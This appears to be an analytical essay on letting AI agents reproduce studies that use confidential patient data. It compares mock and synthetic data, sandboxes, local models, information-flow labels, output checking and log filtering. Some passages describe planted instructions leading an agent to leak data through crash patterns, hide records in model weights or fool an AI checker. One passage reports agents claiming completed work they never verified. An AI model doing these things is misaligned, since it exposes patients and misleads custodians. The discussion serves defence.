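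OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* acknowledges that logs from real runs can contain small amounts of patient-level data. It bars researchers from using commands that print rows, columns or single values on real data, and from sending code with such commands to the shared repository. An agent that usually prints a few rows after an error would have to stop doing so. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, researchers can see the logs only inside the secure environment, and the log policy allows their release only in exceptional circumstances.

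Since December 2025, researchers have seen only the last 10 kilobytes of each log, according to OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025). If each row of the hospital file were 60 characters long, that would still be enough to show more than 150 patients. According to the notice, accidental printing is rare, and everyone who can open a log already has approval to work with the data. The greater danger is that a researcher copies the message into a chat with a cloud model.

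Smith and colleagues' workflow allows the researcher to report an error to the AI as long as she removes any real data first. She can also use the error to improve the simulated file, for example by adding an invented date in the same unusual format. Either way, a person has to read the log and decide what to pass on to the agent. That is manageable for three repairs but not for the 100 attempts at each table that Kubota and colleagues allowed.

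The hospital could automate the job with a program that returns only the line number, the type of error and the number of affected rows. "Line 12, date conversion, 40 rows" would show the agent where to look without revealing anyone's birth date. The agent might still have to guess the date format, so it would probably need more runs.

Even a bare report of success or failure can leak information. Someone could write a program that crashes only if a particular patient has a particular diagnosis, then learn the diagnosis from whether it crashed. An honest agent has no reason to write such a program, but one that follows planted instructions might. A hospital that accepted code from strangers would need to review it and limit the number of runs.

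### Oddities missing from synthetic data

A program can also fail on the real data without producing an error message. Suppose every birth date in the synthetic file has the same format. The agent's program handles all the artificial patients correctly, but on the real file it repeats the original script's mistake and drops the 300 adults whose dates are in another format. Its table then matches the published one exactly, and the agent reports a successful reproduction even though the published result contains the same error.

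Mock data are especially likely to hide such problems. In RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), a participant asks how researchers can judge the quality of messy patient data they cannot see. The answer given is that the records are indeed messy, and that OpenSAFELY's stand-in data are dummy data rather than truly synthetic. Smith and colleagues warn that even careful simulations may miss features such as excess zeros or correlations between columns.

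Some confidential files also lack irregularities found in the original data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidelines for Requesting Results of Analysis on the Confidential Data* say that the file used for SIPP validation has estimates in place of originally missing answers. An agent could use it to test a regression, but not to test how a paper's authors handled missing answers in the original survey.

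These gaps matter because reproductions often fail during data cleaning, as the Institute for Replication's psychology project found. An agent that never sees the raw file is therefore least reliable at the stage that most needs checking.

The program can partly remedy this by counting rows at every step and reporting how many values it could not interpret. For the hospital study, it might return "12,000 rows read, 300 birth dates unreadable". That summary would reveal the mistake without showing anyone's record, although the hospital would have to withhold very small counts. The agent must also anticipate what to check, whereas someone looking at the raw file might notice the strange dates by chance.

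### How well synthetic findings hold up

Two projects from 2026 measured the gap between synthetic and real data in different ways. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, propose an audit that a custodian can carry out before releasing a synthetic file. The custodian first sets aside a sample of real records and fixes the intended use of the file and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The audit trains one prediction model on the synthetic file and another on real records, then compares their average errors on the protected sample. The file passes only if:

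|estimated gap| + margin of uncertainty ≤ tolerance

The margin can change whether a synthetic table passes. One table had an estimated gap of 0.0139, below the tolerance of 0.02, but it failed because the margin raised the total to 0.0212.

Only one of 18 tables made by neural-network generators passed the first round of tests, which used US survey data and telescope readings. None of 12 passed the second round, which used only survey data and had stricter tolerances. A simpler method called a Gaussian copula, which models each column's distribution and the correlations between columns, passed every time, but narrowly and with help from a rule that rounded the tolerances up.

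The neural networks used default settings and were trained on only 4,000 records. The same types of generator passed an earlier, less rigorous test with 16,000 records. The results are therefore more a warning about small datasets, such as those from a single hospital, than about neural networks in general.

A file could pass the audit and still be unsuitable for some replications. The test measures how well a model predicts an outcome from tidy data, so it does not show whether the file contains the odd dates that break a cleaning script. Passing also does not show that the file is private, since Opoku and Banahene note that a generator that simply copied its training records would pass. Repeated audits could also expose the protected sample. With one method, an attacker could reconstruct it after about half as many queries as it has records, and an agent could easily send that many if nobody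 stopped it.

Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, asked researchers to use synthetic data and then checked their findings. The real data described when pupils at a Japanese secondary school studied mathematics, with 120 pupils in each of three years. The team released a differentially private summary, with ε = 1, of how often pupils did no studying at different times of day. Three language models used this summary, without access to any real pupil's record, to write programs that generated artificial pupils.

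Four researchers analysed the artificial pupils' data and sent in 25 requests to run their code on the real data. They scored each request 0 if none of its findings held up, 0.5 if some did and 1 if most did. Eight requests scored 0, sixteen scored 0.5 and one scored 1. Ito and colleagues report the average of 0.36 as 36% of findings validated. That percentage is rough because the scale has only three points. The yearly averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.50, even though the three synthetic files were about equally close to the real data on a standard statistical measure.

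This was a small study, and the language models had very little information about the pupils, but it still shows how risky it would be to publish findings from synthetic data alone. Replication is a more suitable use because the agent starts with a known analysis and doesn't have to find a pattern in the artificial data. Ito and colleagues similarly consider OpenSAFELY's random data suitable for testing existing hypotheses but not for exploration. An agent that went on to devise its own robustness checks and extensions would again be using artificial data for exploration.

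### What validation does to the privacy guarantee

Ito and colleagues returned the real results without noise, because noise could have made valid findings look false. They concede that this breaks the guarantee of differential privacy for the process as a whole. The guarantee still covers the artificial pupils, but anyone who also has the validation results may learn more than it allows.

They therefore use a weaker measure, based on how well an attacker could tell whether a particular pupil was in the data. Its parameter compares this task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are that many standard deviations apart, so zero means the attacker can only guess. If the synthetic file has a value of μ and the validation results have a value of ν, the combined value is:

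√(μ² + ν²)

For example, if μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.4, the total would be 0.5. The value of μ is more trustworthy because it comes from a mathematical proof, whereas the researchers estimated ν by running each analysis on 64 resampled datasets that contained a pupil and 64 that did not. They acknowledge that a better attack might succeed more often. The measure also does not rule out that someone could reconstruct part of the dataset.

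They judged the added risk moderate, and found that it depended more on the type of analysis than on the number of results. One researcher's requests leaked far more than the others', even though they returned relatively few numbers. That researcher searched for causal relationships with a method that is sensitive to outliers, which may explain the difference. Checks that deliberately look for influential records, such as the small-removal test of Schwartz and colleagues, could be risky for the same reason. A hospital that limited only the number of results an agent could request would overlook this risk.

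### Hiding files from a coding assistant

Many researchers already have the confidential file on their own computer and have no custodian to run their code. For them, Smith and colleagues consider a second computer the strongest practical protection. One machine holds the real data and has no AI tools, while the agent works on the other with simulated data. The researcher copies finished code to the first machine and runs it there. Because ordinary software increasingly includes AI features, Smith and colleagues suggest disconnecting the first machine from the internet while it handles the data.

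A sandbox, a closed workspace on one computer, is a weaker alternative. Smith and colleagues advise researchers to put only the project folder in it, keep passwords and access keys elsewhere, and block network access or allow only the model provider's address. They also recommend treating the workspace as temporary so nothing sensitive accumulates. But if the project folder contains the real data and the model runs in the cloud, the sandbox does not stop rows of it from reaching the provider.

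Some programs let researchers hide files from an assistant. Positron, an editor for statistical programming, has a setting that can exclude every CSV file, a common format for tables. But a patient table stored as a CSV may also be open in the program's memory, which Positron's assistant can read, or saved in another file type. A written instruction telling the assistant to ignore a folder gives even weaker protection than this setting.

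AI tools can also run without the researcher's knowledge. A forgotten line in R's start-up file can connect to a cloud model every time R opens. Smith and colleagues wrote an R package, confideR, that generates simulated data and looks for such connections, but they warn that it cannot detect all of them.

### Running a local model beside the data

A custodian such as the hospital could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers with no outside connection. The agent could then read the real errors, notice the strange birth dates and repair its code as often as needed without any data reaching the model's provider.

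Running the model locally does not make the agent's work safe to publish. The agent can still copy patient data into notebooks and logs, and its results can reveal individuals. Planted instructions could make it alter the analysis, but they could not make it send data out without a network connection. Smith and colleagues consider it safer to disable network access than to trust the program's own settings.

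The best open-weight models were close to the best closed ones by August 2026. Smith and colleagues list scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix 500 real software faults:

| Model | Faults fixed | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | Provider's cloud |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Provider's cloud |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 93.4% | Large server with several graphics processors |
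| Muse Glimmer 30B (open-weight) | 76.0% | Workstation with one graphics processor |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 72.4% | Workstation with one graphics processor |

A hospital with a large server would therefore give up about three percentage points, while one with a single workstation would give up about 20. These scores come from different testers, and the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test may not show differences between them. The test also measures how well models fix software, which is a different task from reproducing a study. In Holtdirk and colleagues' experiment, the open-weight GLM-5.1 recovered more effect sizes than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

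Permission to use a model may be a bigger obstacle than the model's ability. OpenSAFELY forbids language models in the code that studies run, and UK LLC prohibits researchers from bringing in any pre-trained model. A custodian could avoid some of the risk of unknown outside files by installing and controlling one approved model itself, but both services would have to change their rules first.

### Restricting where labelled data may go

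Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data can go. In the hospital study, the custodian might label the admissions file "patient data, this machine only". Every table that the agent derives from the file inherits the label. If the agent then tries to put a patient's postcode into a web search, separate software checks the label and blocks the search, whether or not the agent recognises that the postcode is sensitive.

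Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced privacy control. Of the controls they survey, only this one addresses both information that leaks through a combination of steps and facts that someone can infer over a whole session. They base this recommendation on a comparison of published work and did not test the controls against each other. They rate information-flow control as "emerging", whereas ordinary access control is mature and should come first because it limits what the agent can reach.

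Replication is a hard case for labels because its final result comes from the restricted data. The regression table inherits the patient label, so someone must decide that the table is safe and remove the label before it can be released. If that decision is wrong, the system will still release the table. A label also cannot delete data the agent has already saved in its memory, a gap that Lahjouji and Colaco find in every control they surveyed.

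If the model runs in the cloud, the rule that stops a postcode from reaching a search engine should also stop it from reaching the model's provider, so the agent could not read the rows it needs for repairs. Some systems avoid this by having the agent plan its steps from trusted instructions before it receives any private data, then holding it to that plan. That could work for a regression that the paper describes clearly, but less well for a cleaning script that needs 20 rounds of trial and error. A custodian could combine labels with a local model, which would let the agent read the patient file but prevent it from passing rows to other tools.

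### The designs compared

The table assumes that the agent uses a cloud model except where the design requires a local one.

| Design | What the agent sees | What the provider sees | What can still leak | Which replication tasks remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock data with a remote run | Paper, codebook, random rows, released results | The same | Released results, and error messages that someone copies out | Rerunning or rewriting a well-described analysis. Faults in cleaning are hard to find |
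| Synthetic data with validation | Paper, codebook, realistic artificial rows, released results | The same | Real facts in an overfitted synthetic file, and comparisons between returned results | The same, with better testing of code before the real run |
| Validation server with differential privacy | Artificial or public data, and noisy results | The same | A limited amount about each person, which grows with every result | Counts and averages. Regressions may be too inaccurate, and repeated attempts use up the privacy budget |
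| Two computers | Simulated rows, and code that the researcher carries across | The same | Anything the researcher copies to the agent's machine | Most analyses, if the researcher does the final repairs |
| Local model in a secure environment | Real rows, errors and results | Nothing | Saved files, logs and released results | Nearly all reproductions, including checks of cleaning. Searching the web for new data needs a separate agent |
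| Information-flow labels | With a cloud model, only unlabelled data. With a local model, real rows too | Only unlabelled data | Data with the wrong label, and results that someone wrongly clears | With a cloud model, analyses that the agent can plan in advance. With a local model, nearly all reproductions |

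## Checking results and files before release

An agent that runs on a local model inside a secure research environment can read every patient's record without sending any to an AI company. But its results, code and logs have to leave the environment before anyone outside can use them. Whether the fifth premise is right that present rules and checks don't stop enough leaks depends partly on how well custodians inspect what goes out.

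### Rules for tables

Output checking starts with figures that are based on few people. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study of staff from secure environments, found that all 22 environments required a minimum number of people behind each figure in a table or graph. Seven set the minimum at five people, two set it at ten, and eight varied it with the data.

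The hospital study might produce this table for patients with one diagnosis:

| Discharged | Did not return | Returned once | Returned more than once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 41 | 12 | 4 | 57 |
| Weekday | 150 | 30 | 15 | 195 |
| Total | 191 | 42 | 19 | 252 |

With a minimum of five, the checker has to hide the 4. But a reader can calculate it from the rest of the row, since 57 − 41 − 12 = 4, so the checker must also hide a second cell, such as the 12. The reader can then tell from the row only that the two missing numbers add up to 16, but can still calculate the 4 from the last column, since 19 − 15 = 4. If the checker also hides the 15 and the 30, the reader can work out only that the original cell is between 0 and 16. The checker has then hidden four numbers to protect one, though the other three were safe to publish by themselves.

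A total for a large group can still expose one member if that person accounts for most of it. Suppose 12 patients spent 400 days in hospital between them. One stayed 350 days, another stayed 30, and the other ten stayed two days each. The patient who stayed 30 days can subtract their own stay from the published total and learn that nobody else stayed longer than 370 days, which is close to the actual longest stay of 350.

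Checkers use dominance rules to catch such cases. The NK rule limits how much of a total can come from its few largest contributors. The top two account for 95% of this total, so it would fail if their limit were 90%. The p% rule compares the sum of the small contributions with the largest one. Here the short stays add up to less than 6% of the longest, so the total would also fail a 10% minimum.

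Many environments treat the rules as starting points and let researchers argue for exceptions, because the same value can be revealing in one table and harmless in another. A zero in the "did not return" column would reveal that everyone in that row came back, whereas a zero for prostate cancer among women reveals nothing.

### Testing results as the researcher makes them

SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, moves some of this work from the checker's desk to the researcher's session. Its core is a free Python package called ACRO, which also works from R and Stata. Preen and colleagues describe the process:

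1. The researcher types the usual command for a table or regression with "acro" in front of it.
2. ACRO produces the result and runs the risk tests beside it. For a table, it builds a matching grid for each test and marks the cells that fail.
3. The researcher immediately sees which rule each cell broke. She can have the cells hidden, drop the result, or ask for an exception and give a reason.
4. At the end of the session, ACRO asks for a reason for any failed result that lacks one. It then saves the results with a report and checksums.
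5. A member of staff opens the report in a viewer and decides what to release.

The custodian sets the limits. By default, ACRO requires ten people per cell and flags a total if the two largest contributors make up 90% of it. A regression needs at least ten more observations than coefficients. A "pass" means only that the result met these minimum standards, and the staff member still makes the final decision.

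An agent inside the environment could use ACRO as easily as a person, and might be more consistent about fixing the problems ACRO flags. It could also write a plausible reason for every exception it requests. A checker should reject Preen and colleagues' sample request, "Trust me, I'm a professor!", but would need a long time to judge a well-written paragraph about each of 60 failed tables.

No figures appear to have been published on how often ACRO misses a risky result or how much staff time it saves. Preen and colleagues expect it to lower costs and reduce human error. Five British secure environments gave feedback during development, and those now deploying the software include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. The developers' automated tests run more than 99% of the Python code. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules catch every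 disclosure.

### Many results, one checker

ACRO checks each result separately. When a researcher asks for a pivot table with totals and has unsafe cells hidden, ACRO also leaves the people in those cells out of the totals. The weekend total in the hospital table would become 53 instead of 57, so a reader couldn't find the hidden count by subtracting the visible cells from the total. But if the same study has already published the 57 in another table, a reader can subtract 53 from it and recover the hidden count of 4.

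Checks on regressions have a similar gap. An agent might submit one regression with all 12,000 patients and another that omits one influential patient. Both easily pass because each has thousands more observations than coefficients, but the difference between their results might reveal that patient's outcome. Preen and colleagues say ACRO does not yet make such comparisons because custodians often lack clear rules for them and because ACRO checks each result as it appears, when the earlier results may be stored elsewhere.

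People can't fill this gap if an agent releases results in bulk. Ten results form 45 pairs, while 600 form 179,700. Even the ordinary checks would strain a small team. At five minutes each, 600 tables would take one person 50 hours. If ACRO passed 90% of them and the checker spent one minute on each pass and five on each failure, the job would still take 14 hours. These timings are invented, but Preen and colleagues cite a finding by DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, that a shortage of staff already limits how far secure environments can grow.

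The hospital could shorten the queue by releasing less. Inside the environment, an agent can compare its regression with the published table, so it might need to export only a statement that they match or a short list of differences. The other 599 tables could stay inside for an approved checker to examine if a dispute arose. An outsider would also have fewer results to compare.

### Simulated attacks on trained models

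A related toolkit, SACRO-ML, tests trained models by attacking them before release. One of its tests simulates membership inference under conditions that favour the attacker. It trains a second model to use the first model's predictions to distinguish records that were in the training data from records that were not, then measures how well the second model does this on other records.

If half of 1,000 test records come from the training data, guessing whether each record does would be correct about 500 times. A score of 520 could easily be luck, but 650 would show that the hospital's model responds differently to records it was trained on. A slower test involves training extra models with and without particular records to estimate how much each record changes the predictions. Other tests involve trying to infer a missing attribute, or checking the model's structure for warning signs, such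 as a decision tree branch that contains only a few patients.

A model can pass all of these tests and still be vulnerable to a different attack. The tests also check for accidental memorisation, so they mostly miss data hidden on purpose. Someone could write patients' details into the last digits of a model's weights with almost no effect on its predictions. Nine of the 22 participants in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* said that algorithms, software and scripts are very hard to check, because a malicious user can hide individual records in them. An agent that followed planted instructions might do the same. At the time of the interviews, only five participants allowed the release of AI models, and eight prohibited it.

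*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release. Each has a priority (must, should or could) and a role responsible for it, such as the researcher or the operator of the secure environment. The framework, RELEASE-AI, also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak could be, so that effort can match the risk.

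In the hospital study, a small model that only approved staff can query would probably belong in a low tier, and a custodian might release it after basic checks. A large model trained on patients with a stigmatised disease, whose weights anyone could download, would belong in a high tier. The custodian might require simulated attacks and differentially private training before releasing it, or let outsiders query it without giving them the file. An agent's failed versions of a model would need the same assessment before release, which is a good reason not to release them.

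### UK Biobank's unfinished export check

UK Biobank's experience shows that data can leak from a closed platform if controls on what leaves it are weak. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the data offered for sale in April had come from the charity's cloud platform, where researchers were supposed to analyse participants' records without taking them away. The charity shut the platform that month.

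It had already started looking for a company to build an automatic export check. The tender notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), estimates the contract at £2 million. The notice describes manual checks as costly and fallible, and as "neither desirable nor feasible" for a resource that led to 5,000 publications in the previous year. That is about 20 per working day, and one publication may need many exported files.

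The planned system scores how much the files could disclose and how credible the researcher is. It combines the two scores into a rating of red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass), and the researcher's score also determines how people review the amber cases. This design suits agents poorly, because a researcher's record of careful work is little guide to how an agent she has just started using will behave.

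The check does not appear to be running as of early December 2026. Collins originally wanted it in place around the end of the year. UK Biobank chose a supplier on 22 May and published the contract details on 28 August. By then the target had moved to early 2027, according to *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins's notice about reopening the platform. Researchers would at first be unable to download any results. Later in 2026, UK Biobank would temporarily check results manually, with limited capacity, although it had previously called that method unfeasible.

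The reopening was delayed from September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but he was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform.

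UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says the airlock will control uploads from untrusted sources as well as downloads, which would make it harder to bring in a replication package with planted instructions. However, neither control covers data held outside the platform, and medConfidential's *Annex 4* (2026) says it is still unclear which projects are exempt from the requirement to work on the platform.

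### Code on public sites

Leaks through public code led UK Biobank to add separate rules. Since 30 April 2026, researchers have had to run its Git Audit Tool on new files before posting code on GitHub. The tool checks a repository and its history for potentially sensitive files. Researchers must also take a training course and register their accounts on public code sites with UK Biobank. It threatens permanent bans for breaking the rules and, where necessary, legal proceedings with institutions. It can also suspend researchers who fail to report a possible leak.

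To find sensitive files that were missed before release, UK Biobank searches sites such as GitHub, Gitee, Hugging Face and Zenodo every day, and aims to examine new public repositories within 24 hours. A fast scan checks the full history of each file for signs of participant data, such as ID numbers. AI agents then read the repositories that need a closer look, work out what each project does and inspect its spreadsheets, notebooks and images. Staff validate the findings before UK Biobank asks for data to be removed.

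A replicating agent may save a cleaned table of ages, diagnoses and outcomes without the ID column, since the regression doesn't use it. The fast scan would then be less likely to find the leak, although it may look for other patterns too. The scan can also mistake synthetic data for real records. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish synthetic files not to use seven-digit IDs, presumably because they look like real ones. It also requires them to build such files only from published summary statistics or simulations that need no individual records, a rule that many generators of realistic data could not meet.

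Scanning after publication can shorten a leak but cannot undo it, because deleting a repository from the host does not remove copies that people or archiving services have already made. UK Biobank and the host may not know who has those copies. The audit tool runs before publication, so it could prevent more harm than the daily scan, provided the agent or the researcher uses it.

### Removing secrets from run logs

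Deciding what to keep in a log is harder, because the details that endanger patients are often the ones an auditor needs. Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that filters an agent's log before saving it. By default, it leaves out prompts, messages, reasoning, command text and tool outputs. If any remaining text looks like a password or key, the full design replaces it with a label. File paths become hashes, which are codes computed from the text, so a patient's number in a file name would not be readable.

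They tested the prototype on their 45 coding sessions, 16 of which contained text that looked like credentials. The filtered log took up about a fifth of the original space and contained no matches for credentials. Filtering only what the researcher typed would have covered just 44 of the 1,326 records with credential-like text. Of the rest, 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were commands or other text it passed to tools.

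If a program saves the full log and cleans it later, the original may survive in a backup or a synchronised folder. Hashing alone is weak protection for short facts such as birth dates. The last 110 years contain only about 40,000 dates, so someone could hash each one and look for a match. Khan and Kumar K S therefore add random text, known as a salt, before hashing. This protects the value only while the salt stays secret.

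Their log still records which tool the agent used, when, and whether the action succeeded. Each entry also contains a hash that depends on the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. But an auditor of the hospital study could not tell whether a command had printed five patients' rows or all 12,000. She also could not read the error message that led the agent to drop 300 adults. A filter that removed only passwords and keys would keep that evidence, but it would also keep the patients' birth dates and diagnoses, which have no distinctive format for it to detect.

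One solution is to keep two logs, one full and one filtered. The full log would stay inside the secure environment, where approved auditors could read it for a fixed period, and the filtered log would be public. The hospital could add to the public log a count of the rows each command displayed, which would help outsiders spot excessive access without exposing anyone's data.

A service can also limit the risk by keeping material only briefly. Metacheck, an open-source tool that screens scientific papers, can rerun a paper's code on its hosted site in a closed workspace with no internet access. It deletes uploaded files after reading them and keeps each report for an hour, so anyone who wants to review a result after that has to run the check again.

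### Letting AI do the checking

If agents produce results faster than people can review them, AI could do the reviewing too. Software can open files without fatigue and find data that a person would overlook, such as white text on a white page. None of the participants interviewed in 2022 thought software could replace human checkers, but they were judging the tools of the time. Eight said they would consider using it as it matured. They also acknowledged that manual checks are slow and prone to error.

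Companies already sell AI tools that check research outputs before release. Lifebit's *Now live* advertises an export check in which "AI takes care of compliance automatically", though this is a sales claim rather than a test result. UK Biobank has more practical experience, but its AI agents examine files that are already public, and staff confirm what they find. No published study appears to measure how often an AI checker approves a research output that would reveal information about a participant. The closest evidence comes from the *AgentPrivArena* tests, where auditing each action before the agent took it reduced leaks but did not eliminate them.

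Even a good checker would miss some sensitive files. If 100 of 10,000 exports contained patient records, a checker with a 5% miss rate would approve five of them. With a 2% false alarm rate, it would also stop 198 harmless files. Staff would have to examine the 293 stopped files instead of all 10,000, but any of the five it missed could contain the whole hospital dataset.

A custodian could measure the miss rate by planting invented patient records in test files and counting how many the checker finds. Small tests give only a rough estimate, since a checker that caught all 300 planted records could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%. The test files would also need to include hard cases, such as a saved regression that contains the underlying data, or two tables that each look safe but together reveal a patient.

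An AI checker adds its own risks. It has to read the files, so if its model runs in the cloud, the check sends unreleased records to an outside company. Instructions hidden in a notebook might cause it to approve the file. If the same model did the analysis and the checking, it could make the same mistake twice, for example by treating a diagnosis code as harmless. Ordinary software that counts the people in each table cell has none of these weaknesses, though it can't judge unusual cases.

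A custodian also should not accept an agent's claim that it has checked its own folder. Khan and Kumar K S found that in 57.8% of the tasks that coding agents marked as complete after editing files, the agent had run no independent check between the edit and the claim of completion. These were software tasks, but an agent could just as easily report that it had cleared a notebook without reopening the file to check.

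Responsibility for a missed leak is clearest when a person approves the release, as with ACRO, where a named member of staff makes the final decision. UK Biobank's planned system could give a file a green rating without anyone reading it. Under UK Biobank's rules for code, the researcher and ultimately the institution are responsible for compliance, and running the audit tool does not seem to change that. If the same rule applied to exports, a researcher could be banned over a file that UK Biobank's own software had approved. UK Biobank would also have less incentive to find out how often the software is wrong, although only UK Biobank could test it on every kind of file that researchers export.
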